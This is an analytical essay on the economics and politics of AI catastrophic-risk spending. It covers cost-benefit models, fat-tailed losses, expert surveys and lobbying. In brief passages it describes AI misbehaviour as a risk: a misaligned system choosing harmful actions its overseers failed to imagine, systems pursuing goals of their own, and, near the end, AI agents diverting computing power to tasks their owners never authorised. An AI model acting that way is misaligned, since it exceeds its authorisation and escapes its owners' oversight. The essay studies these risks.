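Ord agrees that governments should spend more but doubts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis will justify enough spending. One reason is that it makes a much weaker case outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth of the American population and, by Ord's reckoning, values each life about a fifth as much. The benefit to Britain would be about 25 times smaller, or $26 billion on the harsh assumptions, while the cost would still be $400 billion. Thornley replied that countries could share the cost, which would help, though Ord pointed out that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

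Ord also objected that a package of measures can pass the cost-benefit test on average while some of the measures fail it. If the benefits are only 1.6 times the cost, a government that examined each measure separately might fund the best ones and drop the rest. Thornley thinks that under more realistic assumptions, each measure could plausibly pass.

Ord's most important objection for a policy-maker is that cost-benefit analysis has some influence on civil servants who must apply cost-effectiveness tests to routine decisions, but much less on voters and elected politicians, many of whom find it boring or even repellent. He argues that concern for future generations can move the public in a way that a benefit-cost ratio can't. Thornley answered that the analysis is meant to determine which measures deserve funding, and that campaigners can use other arguments to win support for them.

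That is a reasonable division of labour, but it doesn't answer Ord's point about politics. American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, so the government already uses the method. But Congress would have to vote to fund a $400 billion programme.

### Counting the benefits of AI

So far, the only cost of safety considered here is money. If safety requires slower development, people will also have to wait longer for AI's possible benefits, which may include cures for diseases.

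Jones had examined these benefits a year earlier in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Suppose advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but had a one-time chance of killing everyone. How large a chance people should accept depends greatly on how much they value extra income once they are already rich, according to Jones's summary of the results in slides from August 2025.

Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, incomes would double about every seven years, bringing one large gain after another. Under this assumption, people should accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because people who already live comfortably gain little from more possessions and would rather have more years to enjoy the ones they have.

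If medical progress from AI also halved the death rate, even people who cared little for extra income should accept a risk of about 25%. From a selfish point of view, it makes no difference whether a person dies of cancer or because of AI, so a large reduction in deaths from disease can justify accepting a considerable risk from AI.

The 33% and 25% figures come from a choice between AI with its risks and a world without its benefits. They are not recommendations, because governments have other options. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, which reworks the model for effective altruists, allows for economic growth without advanced AI, and this weakens the case for accepting a high risk. It also adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety.

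Suppose one person in a hundred dies each year and advanced AI would halve that rate. Delaying it by a year would then raise each person's chance of dying by half a percentage point on average. Judged by each person's risk of death alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than that amount, which is half of a 1% risk but only a twentieth of a 10% risk. The required reduction is somewhat smaller if we count years of life lost instead of deaths, because disease mostly kills old people and extinction would kill children too.

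The 2025 model leaves this trade-off out. It takes AI development as given and treats safety as something a society can buy separately. Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Gans goes further, saying that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. That is too sweeping, as testing, security and research into controlling AI also aim to reduce the risk. But if Gans is even partly right, a safety budget measured only in dollars leaves out the benefits lost by slowing AI.

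### How much risk does a dollar remove?

The effect of spending is the least certain number in all these calculations. Surveys and tournaments, though imperfect, provide estimates of the probability of catastrophe. For the effect of a dollar, Jones chose a wide range of values and drew from it at random, while Shulman and Thornley relied on a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the current evidence, and claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but nobody has measured how much the package would reduce the risk.

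The two sets of assumptions also differ widely. At the rate in Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same money would lower it by at least 0.1 points, more than twenty times as much. A difference that large can determine whether the spending is worthwhile. Some of it may be real, because their package deals with three dangers and includes well-understood measures against pandemics.

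A government can partly get around this by asking how effective a programme would have to be to justify its cost. In the August slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, which is about $300 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the programme has to reduce it by about one part in 330. If the programme costs $100 billion a year for ten years, it has to reduce the risk by about one part in 33.

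Officials can have a more sensible discussion about whether a particular programme would reduce the risk than about the effect of "AI safety spending" in general. A laboratory that tests whether models can help people make biological weapons might find a dangerous model before its release. Research into how AI systems reason might produce nothing useful, or might solve a problem that blocks all other progress. Safety spending could even increase the risk, for example by reassuring a company enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

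Returns also fall as spending rises. Shulman and Thornley give an example with engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would cut it by only another quarter of a point, for the same price. Early successes in AI safety would therefore be a poor guide to what another billion dollars would achieve after many billions had already been spent.

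### Actual spending

Shulman and Thornley wrote that the world spent less than $100 million a year on reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from AI. That figure is badly out of date. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November by the grant-making platform Manifund, lists donations from the main philanthropic funders that add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another.

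More than half of the 2026 total comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and that it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

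The total excludes most government spending and what AI companies spend on making their own models safe. It also excludes some gifts in kind, such as computing power worth $250 million that the chip company Nvidia has promised to British researchers over five years. The true figure is therefore higher, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much higher.

| Yearly amount | US dollars | Multiple of 2026 philanthropy |
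|---|---|---|
| Expected philanthropy in 2026 | $1.85 billion | 1 |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Jones's cautious formula, life worth $750,000 | $2.5 billion | 1.3 |
| Jones's cautious formula, life worth $10 million | $33 billion | 18 |
| 1% of US GDP | $310 billion | 168 |

The formula's budgets in the table are ten-year totals. The last row is the minimum Jones recommends. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even if companies and governments together spent four times as much as philanthropists, the total would be about $9 billion, well short of the $33 billion.

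But donors already give more each year than Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI, and almost as much as the formula would justify using the value of life implied by asteroid spending. Whether the world is spending too little on AI safety depends much more on what the next few billion dollars would achieve than it did when total spending was $100 million.

Many people want funding for this work. One small fund on Manifund's list received 581 applications for $1 million in funding and supported 33 of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly supports work on reducing existential risk from AI, expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. These figures don't measure how much the projects will reduce the risk.

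## Does expected damage still guide a decision when rare disasters make up most of it?

The calculations so far have mostly treated a catastrophe as an event of one size. In Jones's spending model, for example, a disaster either kills everyone or doesn't happen. Many real hazards vary widely in size, and for some of them the rarest and largest events make up most of the expected damage. Statisticians call such losses fat-tailed.

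Human height has a thin tail. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that 95% of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3 and that nobody on record has reached 9 ft. One man's height therefore can't change the average much. Share prices have fat tails, as do pandemics, wars and earthquakes. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of American shares, was 50.3%. If prices had followed a bell curve, as heights do, the record would have been about 16%.

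### Ten incidents a year

Suppose a country has ten AI incidents a year, each costing at least $1 million, and the chance that an incident costs more than x is (x₀/x)^1.1, where x₀ is $1 million. A loss ten times larger is about 12.6 times rarer. Half of all incidents cost less than $1.9 million, but the average is $11 million.

| Cost of incident | How often | Share of expected damage from incidents above this cost |
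|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | Every incident | 100% |
| Over $10 million | 1 in 13 | 79% |
| Over $100 million | 1 in 158 | 63% |
| Over $1 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| Over $1 trillion | 1 in 4 million | 25% |

The expected damage is $110 million a year. Half of it comes from incidents that cost over $1 billion, which happen about once in 200 years. A measure that prevented only those incidents would be worth $55 million a year, the same as a measure that prevented all the smaller ones.

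After ten years, the country has a record of about 100 incidents. There is a 95% chance that none of them cost over $1 billion. Records without such an incident show an average loss of about $5.5 million per incident, half the true figure. If one incident did cost over $1 billion, it would add at least $10 million to the average, and officials would probably overestimate the danger. Officials would need about 600 years of records to have a 95% chance of seeing an incident that large.

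Even if officials knew that losses followed this kind of formula, they would have to estimate the exponent, 1.1, from their 100 incidents, and their estimate would typically be off by about 0.1. If the exponent were 1.3, preventing the billion-dollar incidents would be worth only $5.5 million a year. If it were 1.0, the average loss would be infinite. Officials therefore can't tell from the record whether to spend $50 million a year on prevention, but spending $5 million would be justified at all three exponents. Expected damage still gives some guidance, though much less than a single figure suggests.

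Nobody knows whether losses from AI follow a formula like this one. AI is also changing too fast for anyone to predict the next ten years of incidents from the last ten.

### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that uncertainty about a probability distribution can be enough to fatten its tails. Suppose a country's future consumption follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Analysts can estimate the width from past data, but they must allow for the chance that the curve is wider than their estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve that is close to the original in the middle but has more probability at the extremes. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as a bell curve's, because extreme events rarely appear in the data.

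Phillips-Robins gives a hypothetical climate example in which doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a 5% chance of warming the planet by more than 5°C. If the probability distribution has a thin tail, there is little chance of warming above about 6°C, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of more than 10°C is above 1%.

Weitzman combined this with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. With the value he uses for this effect, a tenfold fall in consumption makes each extra dollar matter 100 times as much. Suppose the chance of a tenfold fall is 1 in 1,000, of a hundredfold fall 1 in 10,000, and of a thousandfold fall 1 in 100,000. Each disaster is a tenth as likely as the one before, but an extra dollar matters 100 times as much in it. Multiplying each chance by the importance of a dollar gives 0.1, then 1, then 10, and the total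 keeps growing as analysts include worse disasters.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that, under assumptions like these, the value of securing a little more consumption for the future has no upper limit, however much evidence people collect. The expected loss from catastrophe is then unlimited too. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost all its income to guard against disaster.

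Weitzman did not take the infinite result literally. To get a finite one, he assumed a floor below which consumption cannot fall, and based it on the value of life. If a life is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the floor is about 0.1%. An extra dollar matters 100 times as much at the lower floor, so a guess about the floor can determine the result. Analysts who leave out the most extreme outcomes, as most climate studies did at the time, are also guessing where to cut off the tail.

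The economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the form of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The main conditions in Weitzman's proof are that the importance of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that analysts have no prior knowledge that makes the worst outcomes extremely unlikely. Phillips-Robins doubts that the loss could be infinite, since people accept small risks of death in exchange for other things they value.

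Weitzman agreed that changing the assumptions easily gives a finite number, but pointed out that the number then depends on which change is made. He was also far more committed to the basic ideas than to their mathematical form (Weitzman 2011). Nordhaus's objection removes the infinite loss, but a government would still have to choose a cutoff.

An AI catastrophe can't kill more people than are alive, so the damage it can do has a natural cutoff. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion. The legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Phillips-Robins cites, puts the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore worth $3.3 billion or $600 million, depending on the figure used. Counting future generations would raise either sum, with no obvious place to stop.

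Multiplying tiny probabilities by sums like these can also lead to absurd advice. Some scientists suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone could justify banning accelerators. Phillips-Robins answers that the larger the estimated benefit, the more suspicious officials should be of the estimate. A policy may well save ten lives, but an analyst who claims that it will save billions has probably made a mistake. This is sensible advice about outlandish claims, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss AI risk, because even the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260.

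### Rules that ignore probability

If the probabilities are this unreliable, a government might try to decide without them. Maximin, the rule Tokson recommends for nontrivial risks, compares policies only by their worst outcomes. Under most versions of the precautionary principle, which has become popular in international and environmental law, governments should act aggressively against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are.

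Some people defend such rules by appealing to "deep uncertainty", a situation in which nobody can give a probability. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as an example. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King have since said the same of pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots".

Phillips-Robins thinks the idea makes no sense for people who have to make decisions. A commuter who refuses to estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway may still take the train, but wouldn't if an attack seemed likely. Similarly, a government that does nothing about a danger is betting that the danger is small or that acting would cost too much.

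This proves less than Phillips-Robins wants, because we can infer from the commuter's choice only that they think the risk is below some level, not that they have good grounds for thinking so.

The main objection to precautionary rules is that they forbid action and inaction alike. Phillips-Robins imagines a regulator deciding whether to approve a heart drug. The drug would probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of patients. Under maximin, the regulator would reject the drug.

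Building advanced AI might destroy humanity, but refusing to build it might mean giving up cures for the worst diseases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that a government can't use the precautionary principle to determine which choice is riskier. Strictly applied, maximin doesn't help either. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still cause extinction in a world without advanced AI, so the worst outcome is the same whether people build it or not. Maximin therefore ranks the two choices equally, even if one is a thousand times more likely to end in disaster.

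Tokson's restriction to nontrivial risks avoids the sillier results, but maximin still can't settle ordinary choices. No policy against pandemics removes the worst case, so maximin gives no basis for choosing between vaccines and air filters, or for deciding how much to spend on either. A weaker precautionary principle, that lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing, avoids these objections, but a government that accepts it still needs some other way to decide what to do.

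### How American agencies must weigh a rule

American federal agencies have instructions for making such decisions. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, they must assess the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. Janet McCabe (2026), in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, quotes the order's instruction to include effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". The detailed guidance is in Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

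In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed amending the circular so that agencies would estimate costs and benefits in numbers even when a policy affects catastrophic risks, and would take fat tails into account. If the result depended heavily on a small chance of an enormous loss, the agency would also have to make a convincing case in words. The aim is to stop agencies from overlooking catastrophic side effects of their own actions, without requiring impossibly precise estimates for rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

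Phillips-Robins also prefers the amendment to the precautionary principle on practical grounds, because cost-benefit analysis is so entrenched in Washington that an attempt to replace it would almost certainly fail. But the amendment would leave officials to judge how convincing the written case must be, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

Circular A-4 applies only to formal rules, so the essay also proposes principles for everything else agencies do. Agencies would keep a register of catastrophic risks, and would not ignore a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. A new executive order would require agencies to report each year on the risks relevant to their work, with expert estimates of how likely and how large they are.

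The White House replaced the September 2003 version of the circular in November 2023, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023). Cordes (2026) notes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the government rescinded the new version in January 2025. Kenkel, who had criticised the draft of that version for departing from standard cost-benefit analysis, confirms that the 2003 version is back in force.

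The general requirement to analyse costs and benefits also remains. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, November 2026) relayed a proposal to exempt rules on taxes and benefit payments from it. But Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) argue in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the Trump administration has weakened the requirement in practice. Agencies must now repeal ten rules for each new one and save at least as much money as the new rule costs. That test compares costs only with cost savings, so it would not count the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

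The Environmental Protection Agency went further in January 2026 and stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing smog and fine particles, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) defends the agency, pointing out that the Clean Air Act requires it to set pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health.

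Even so, this is a bad precedent for AI. The evidence on AI catastrophes is far thinner than the evidence on the health effects of air pollution, which researchers have studied for decades. An agency that applied the same standard to an AI rule would count developers' costs but put no value on preventing the disaster the rule might avert.

Other departments leave officials more room for judgement. A Transportation Department rule from April 2026 requires officials either to do a cost-benefit analysis or to give a reasoned explanation of why the expected impact or the need for safety makes one unnecessary. They can also adopt a rule that fails the cost-benefit test if they explain why, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). A similar provision would let an AI regulator act without a credible figure for expected damage.

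### Scenarios and underwriters

People cannot estimate the probability of a disaster they have not thought of. They also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, which Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce both problems.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack has happened, but the details let each insurer work out which of the buildings and workers it covers the contamination would reach.

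Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write equally detailed stories about AI. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI model to find a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. A second team of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, then estimates how often such an attack would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these estimates with the record of real incidents, publish the results and commission another story. They keep the teams separate so that the underwriters can be sceptical and give a terrifying story a frequency close to zero.

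A compound Poisson model turns the estimates into a distribution of total losses. It treats the number of disasters in a period as random, with a fixed average frequency, then draws a loss for each one and adds up the losses. Suppose the underwriters expect a $10 billion disaster once in 50 years and a $1 trillion disaster once in 1,000 years. Over ten years, the expected damage is $2 billion from the smaller disaster and $10 billion from the larger one. The model gives an 81% chance of no disaster in that period and a 1% chance of at least one trillion-dollar disaster. Analysts who had never thought of the larger disaster would put the expected damage at $2 billion, a sixth of the $12 billion total.

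The method can't supply evidence that the frequencies are right, because underwriters of an imaginary disaster have no past claims to check their estimates against. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume they average out to zero. If all the underwriters shared a bias, more rounds would only repeat it. The Atlanta exercise doesn't help, because its questions to insurers cover the size of their losses, not how often such attacks happen. *Dark Speculation* also reports no trial of the full method on AI.

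Fat tails also remain a problem for the model, which assumes that losses have a finite average and a moment-generating function. On Weitzman's definition, this mathematical summary of the losses is finite only when their tail is thin. The formulas for the estimates' precision also work only if the variance is finite, and it is infinite in the example of ten incidents a year. Carpenter and colleagues cite related models that can handle extreme losses, but analysts using one would still have to decide how fat the tail is, with hardly any data.

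The model also treats disasters as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues expect real attacks to cluster after someone discovers a new weakness. The total leaves out every disaster the writers fail to think of, however many stories they write, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that this could make analysts overconfident. A misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions because its overseers had not imagined them.

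The stories may be more useful for finding places to intervene than for calculating the total risk. In the subway example, a monitoring system might detect the terrorist's request to the AI model, and the security services could then check laboratories for the materials. Monitoring that costs $50 million a year and prevents attacks that each do $10 billion of damage is worth the money if such attacks would otherwise happen more often than once in 200 years.

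## Who would bear the harm, and who gains from taking the risk?

In the subway example, an AI company would probably have to pay for the monitoring, which would protect passengers in New York. Expected damage is a single total, so a government that looks only at the total can't see that one group pays and another is protected. The most detailed evidence on who is exposed to AI's dangers, and who could prevent them, comes from the 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted in late 2025.

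### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. Saeri and colleagues held rounds in September, October and November 2025 with experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. The questions covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

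For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming governments and companies would add no new safeguards and once assuming they would take practical, cost-effective measures. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

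The finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe assumes no new safeguards. With practical measures, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. No risk fell below 5%. The table shows some of the highest-rated risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical measures |
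|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems that pursue goals of their own | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarise the panel's beliefs and are not measured frequencies. Small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. One disaster could also count under several headings, so 18 risks of 10% each do not make a catastrophe almost certain.

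The threshold also covers very different events. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year. At $10 billion a year, routine losses would reach half the new threshold in five years. A million deaths, valued at $10 million each, would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The 11% for inequality and unemployment and the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore describe harms of different sizes.

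The experts also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 for how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. AI users, and members of the public whom AI affects indirectly, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but mostly 3 or less for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI typically had 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also had 4 or 5 for responsibility. The companies that supply computing power and data seemed the least vulnerable, with a rating of 2 for most risks.

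The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors. They rated national security 4 to 5 for weapons and dangerous capabilities, and the information sector 4 to 5 for disinformation and loss of privacy. They gave health care a 4 for several risks, including overreliance on AI, and gave hotels, restaurants, farms and factories only 2 or 3, largely because they use less AI. Taking AI use into account is sensible when rating everyday failures, but an epidemic that AI had helped to start would force even restaurants that use no AI to close.

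### Between firms and the public

People in danger often depend on others to prevent the harm, as airline passengers depend on engineers. Saeri and colleagues point out that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give aircraft manufacturers a reason to protect passengers, whereas the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

Developers could face lawsuits, a ruined reputation and stricter regulation after a disaster, but their losses might be only a small part of the total harm.

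Suppose delaying a new model by a month would cost its developer $200 million in profit and its customers $300 million in lost benefits. The delay would also lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, an expected saving of $1 billion. For society as a whole, the delay saves twice what it costs. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, waiting saves it $50 million and costs it $200 million, so it releases the model. The developer would gain from waiting only if it had to bear more than 20% of the damage, or $20 billion, and a company with less than that in assets could not pay it.

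*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a similar problem for companies that use AI. If a security breach costs the company L and costs outsiders e times as much, the total damage is (1 + e) × L. The 5% share in the example corresponds to an e of 19. Companies in the model count only their own losses, so whenever e is above zero, they never use less AI than would be best for society, and may use more. The risk to themselves can still make them use less AI than they would in a world without breaches.

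Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. For example, investigators might never find out which model, if any, helped start an epidemic.

This is the best supported of the gaps, though the support is expert opinion and theory. Nobody has measured what share of the damage from an AI catastrophe the developer would bear, because no such catastrophe has happened.

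### Between countries

A country with leading AI companies collects most of the profits and can regulate the companies directly. Other countries get some of the benefits by using the models, but they have little say over how carefully the companies build them.

The Delphi study provides little information about this gap because it treats the public as a single worldwide group. Of the 211 experts whose region was recorded, 167 were from North America or Europe and two were from Africa. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, does note that if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities, the world may still be at risk from countries that don't.

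Cost-benefit analysis gives a rough idea of how much a national government overlooks. Shulman and Thornley's package would save 181,500 American lives on average, but the same reduction in risk would save at least 5 million lives worldwide, so a government that counted only Americans would leave out about 96% of the lives saved.

### Between rich and poor

Evidence on income mostly concerns the ordinary gains from AI, and it is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes controlled studies in which less skilled workers improved most when they used AI, while highly skilled workers gained a little speed and sometimes did slightly worse work. It also cites research on American firms in which the gains from investing in AI went mainly to larger firms, and models in which automation raises the return on wealth while the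 lowest wages stagnate. Both could be true, since AI might narrow the gap between employees in the same job while widening the gap between employees and shareholders.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that the owners of AI, large technology firms and highly skilled workers will gain first, and that many of the gains will spread later. If a catastrophe happened before then, poorer people would have been exposed to the risk while gaining very little.

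There is no comparable evidence on who would suffer most in the catastrophe itself. Savings and a house in the country might help a rich family through an epidemic or a long blackout, but they would be no use against extinction.

Poorer people may have reason to accept more risk from AI. In Jones's model of AI's benefits, people accept more risk when extra income matters more to them, and it usually matters most to those who have least. But this argument for taking risks holds only if the extra income reaches them.

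### Between generations

Later generations can't vote, sue a developer or buy its shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives pollution as an example of a harm that AI companies already pass on to them. Extinction would prevent them from existing at all, and philosophers disagree about whether that harms anyone. The answer matters for policy because counting just one future generation nearly doubled the best budget in Jones's spending model. That result comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody can survey people who haven't been born. Later generations would also inherit AI's benefits, so excessive caution could hurt them, though they would lose far less from a delay of a few years than from extinction.

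The interests of people alive today also differ by age. Suppose again that advanced AI would halve everyone's yearly chance of dying, and that a one-year delay would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. For an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the delay adds five percentage points to the risk of death, fifty times the reduction in extinction risk. For a ten-year-old with a 0.01% chance, it adds only 0.005 points. If both think only of their own survival, the 85-year-old should oppose the delay and the child, who can't vote, should want it.

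### Why a few firms can outweigh everyone else

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that each year a safety rule would cost five AI companies $400 million each and reduce expected damage to 330 million Americans by $10 billion. The public would gain five times what the companies lose, but each citizen would gain only about $30, whether or not they campaigned for the rule. Each company would save $400 million a year if the rule were defeated, so it has a much stronger reason to lobby.

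Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, applies Olson's reasoning to the AI industry. To predict what a government will do, Callander looks less at opinion polls than at the political strength of the organised groups on each side. An industry's strength depends on how many voters it employs or does business with, where those voters live, how sympathetic the public is to it, and how much money it has. All of these can shift in the industry's favour as it grows, so by the time a government has learned which rules it needs, the industry may be strong enough to block them.

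The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the idea by sorting policies according to whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples in the table come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford handout.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
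| **Many pay** | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

As Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, Wilson classified proposed policy changes, so one industry can fall into several categories. A law that shields AI developers from lawsuits would be client politics, because a few companies gain and the burden is spread across many people. A law that makes them test their models would be entrepreneurial politics. The name refers to the political entrepreneur, such as a campaigner or an ambitious senator, who has to mobilize a public that would otherwise not get involved.

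Large groups whose members each have little at stake sometimes win against small groups with a lot at stake. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) calls Olson's theory "seriously incomplete" because it could not explain American environmental law. Clean air benefits everyone a little and costs a few industries a lot, yet Congress passed strict laws and companies spent enormous sums to comply. Melnick gives much of the credit to activists who copied the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Nader publicly labelled politicians' votes as for or against consumers, which gave election opponents something to use, rather than trying to organise millions of consumers. Environmental groups did the same with the "Dirty Dozen", a list of the worst voting records in Congress.

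AI campaigners could copy this too, but from a weaker position. By 1989 about 70% of Americans agreed that environmental standards could not be too high, whatever the cost, and many could see or smell the pollution. Even with that support, amendments to the Clean Air Act came up in nearly every Congress of the 1980s but didn't pass until 1990. But Melnick lists dread of cancer and of invisible pathogens among the movement's strengths, so people don't have to see a danger to campaign against it.

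Companies may also favour regulation. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns that AI safety rules are especially prone to "Bootlegger and Baptist" coalitions. The name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws shut down their legal competition. A large AI company might similarly welcome expensive tests that smaller rivals can't afford. This is a good reason to read a bill closely, but not to reject it. Melnick found that the bootleggers usually have less influence than the Baptists and rarely get such laws passed without them.

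For AI itself, the evidence that organised firms are winning is mostly circumstantial. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an opinion piece, cites a stalled bill in London, a reduced law in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and says the public was never the organised side. That fits Olson's theory, but governments may also have held back because they doubted the danger or wanted economic growth. Having only a few firms at the frontier also makes some of a regulator's work easier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the law can track what these firms are doing without a huge increase in state capacity.

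### Would a shared fate change this?

Extinction seems to be an exception to this, because owners, executives and ministers would die too. But a catastrophe that killed a million people would kill about one person in 8,000, and nearly all the owners would survive.

Even when the risk is extinction, the people who decide to take it bear only part of the expected harm. Suppose an executive will get a $1 million bonus for releasing a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, the executive's own expected loss is $10,000. Across the whole population, the release adds 8 million expected deaths, a loss of $80 trillion. Executives would have to value their own lives at $1 billion for the added risk to cancel out the bonus. Most people also care about their families and about strangers, which should make real executives more careful than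 the one in this example.

The executive also has to believe in the danger. If five developers could each release the same model, and their estimates of the risk range from 0.01% to 10%, four might hold back out of fear for their own lives, but the one with the lowest estimate would still release it.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives another reason why a shared loss may not restrain anyone. In its economic model, companies hand computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks the owners never authorised. As agents across the economy divert more, a disaster becomes more likely, and it would destroy the same share of everyone's income, owners and workers alike. Each investor knows this but is too small to change the risk, so they ignore their own effect on it when deciding how much AI to install. In the simplest version of the model,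 under certain conditions, people would be better off if all investors cut back slightly together.

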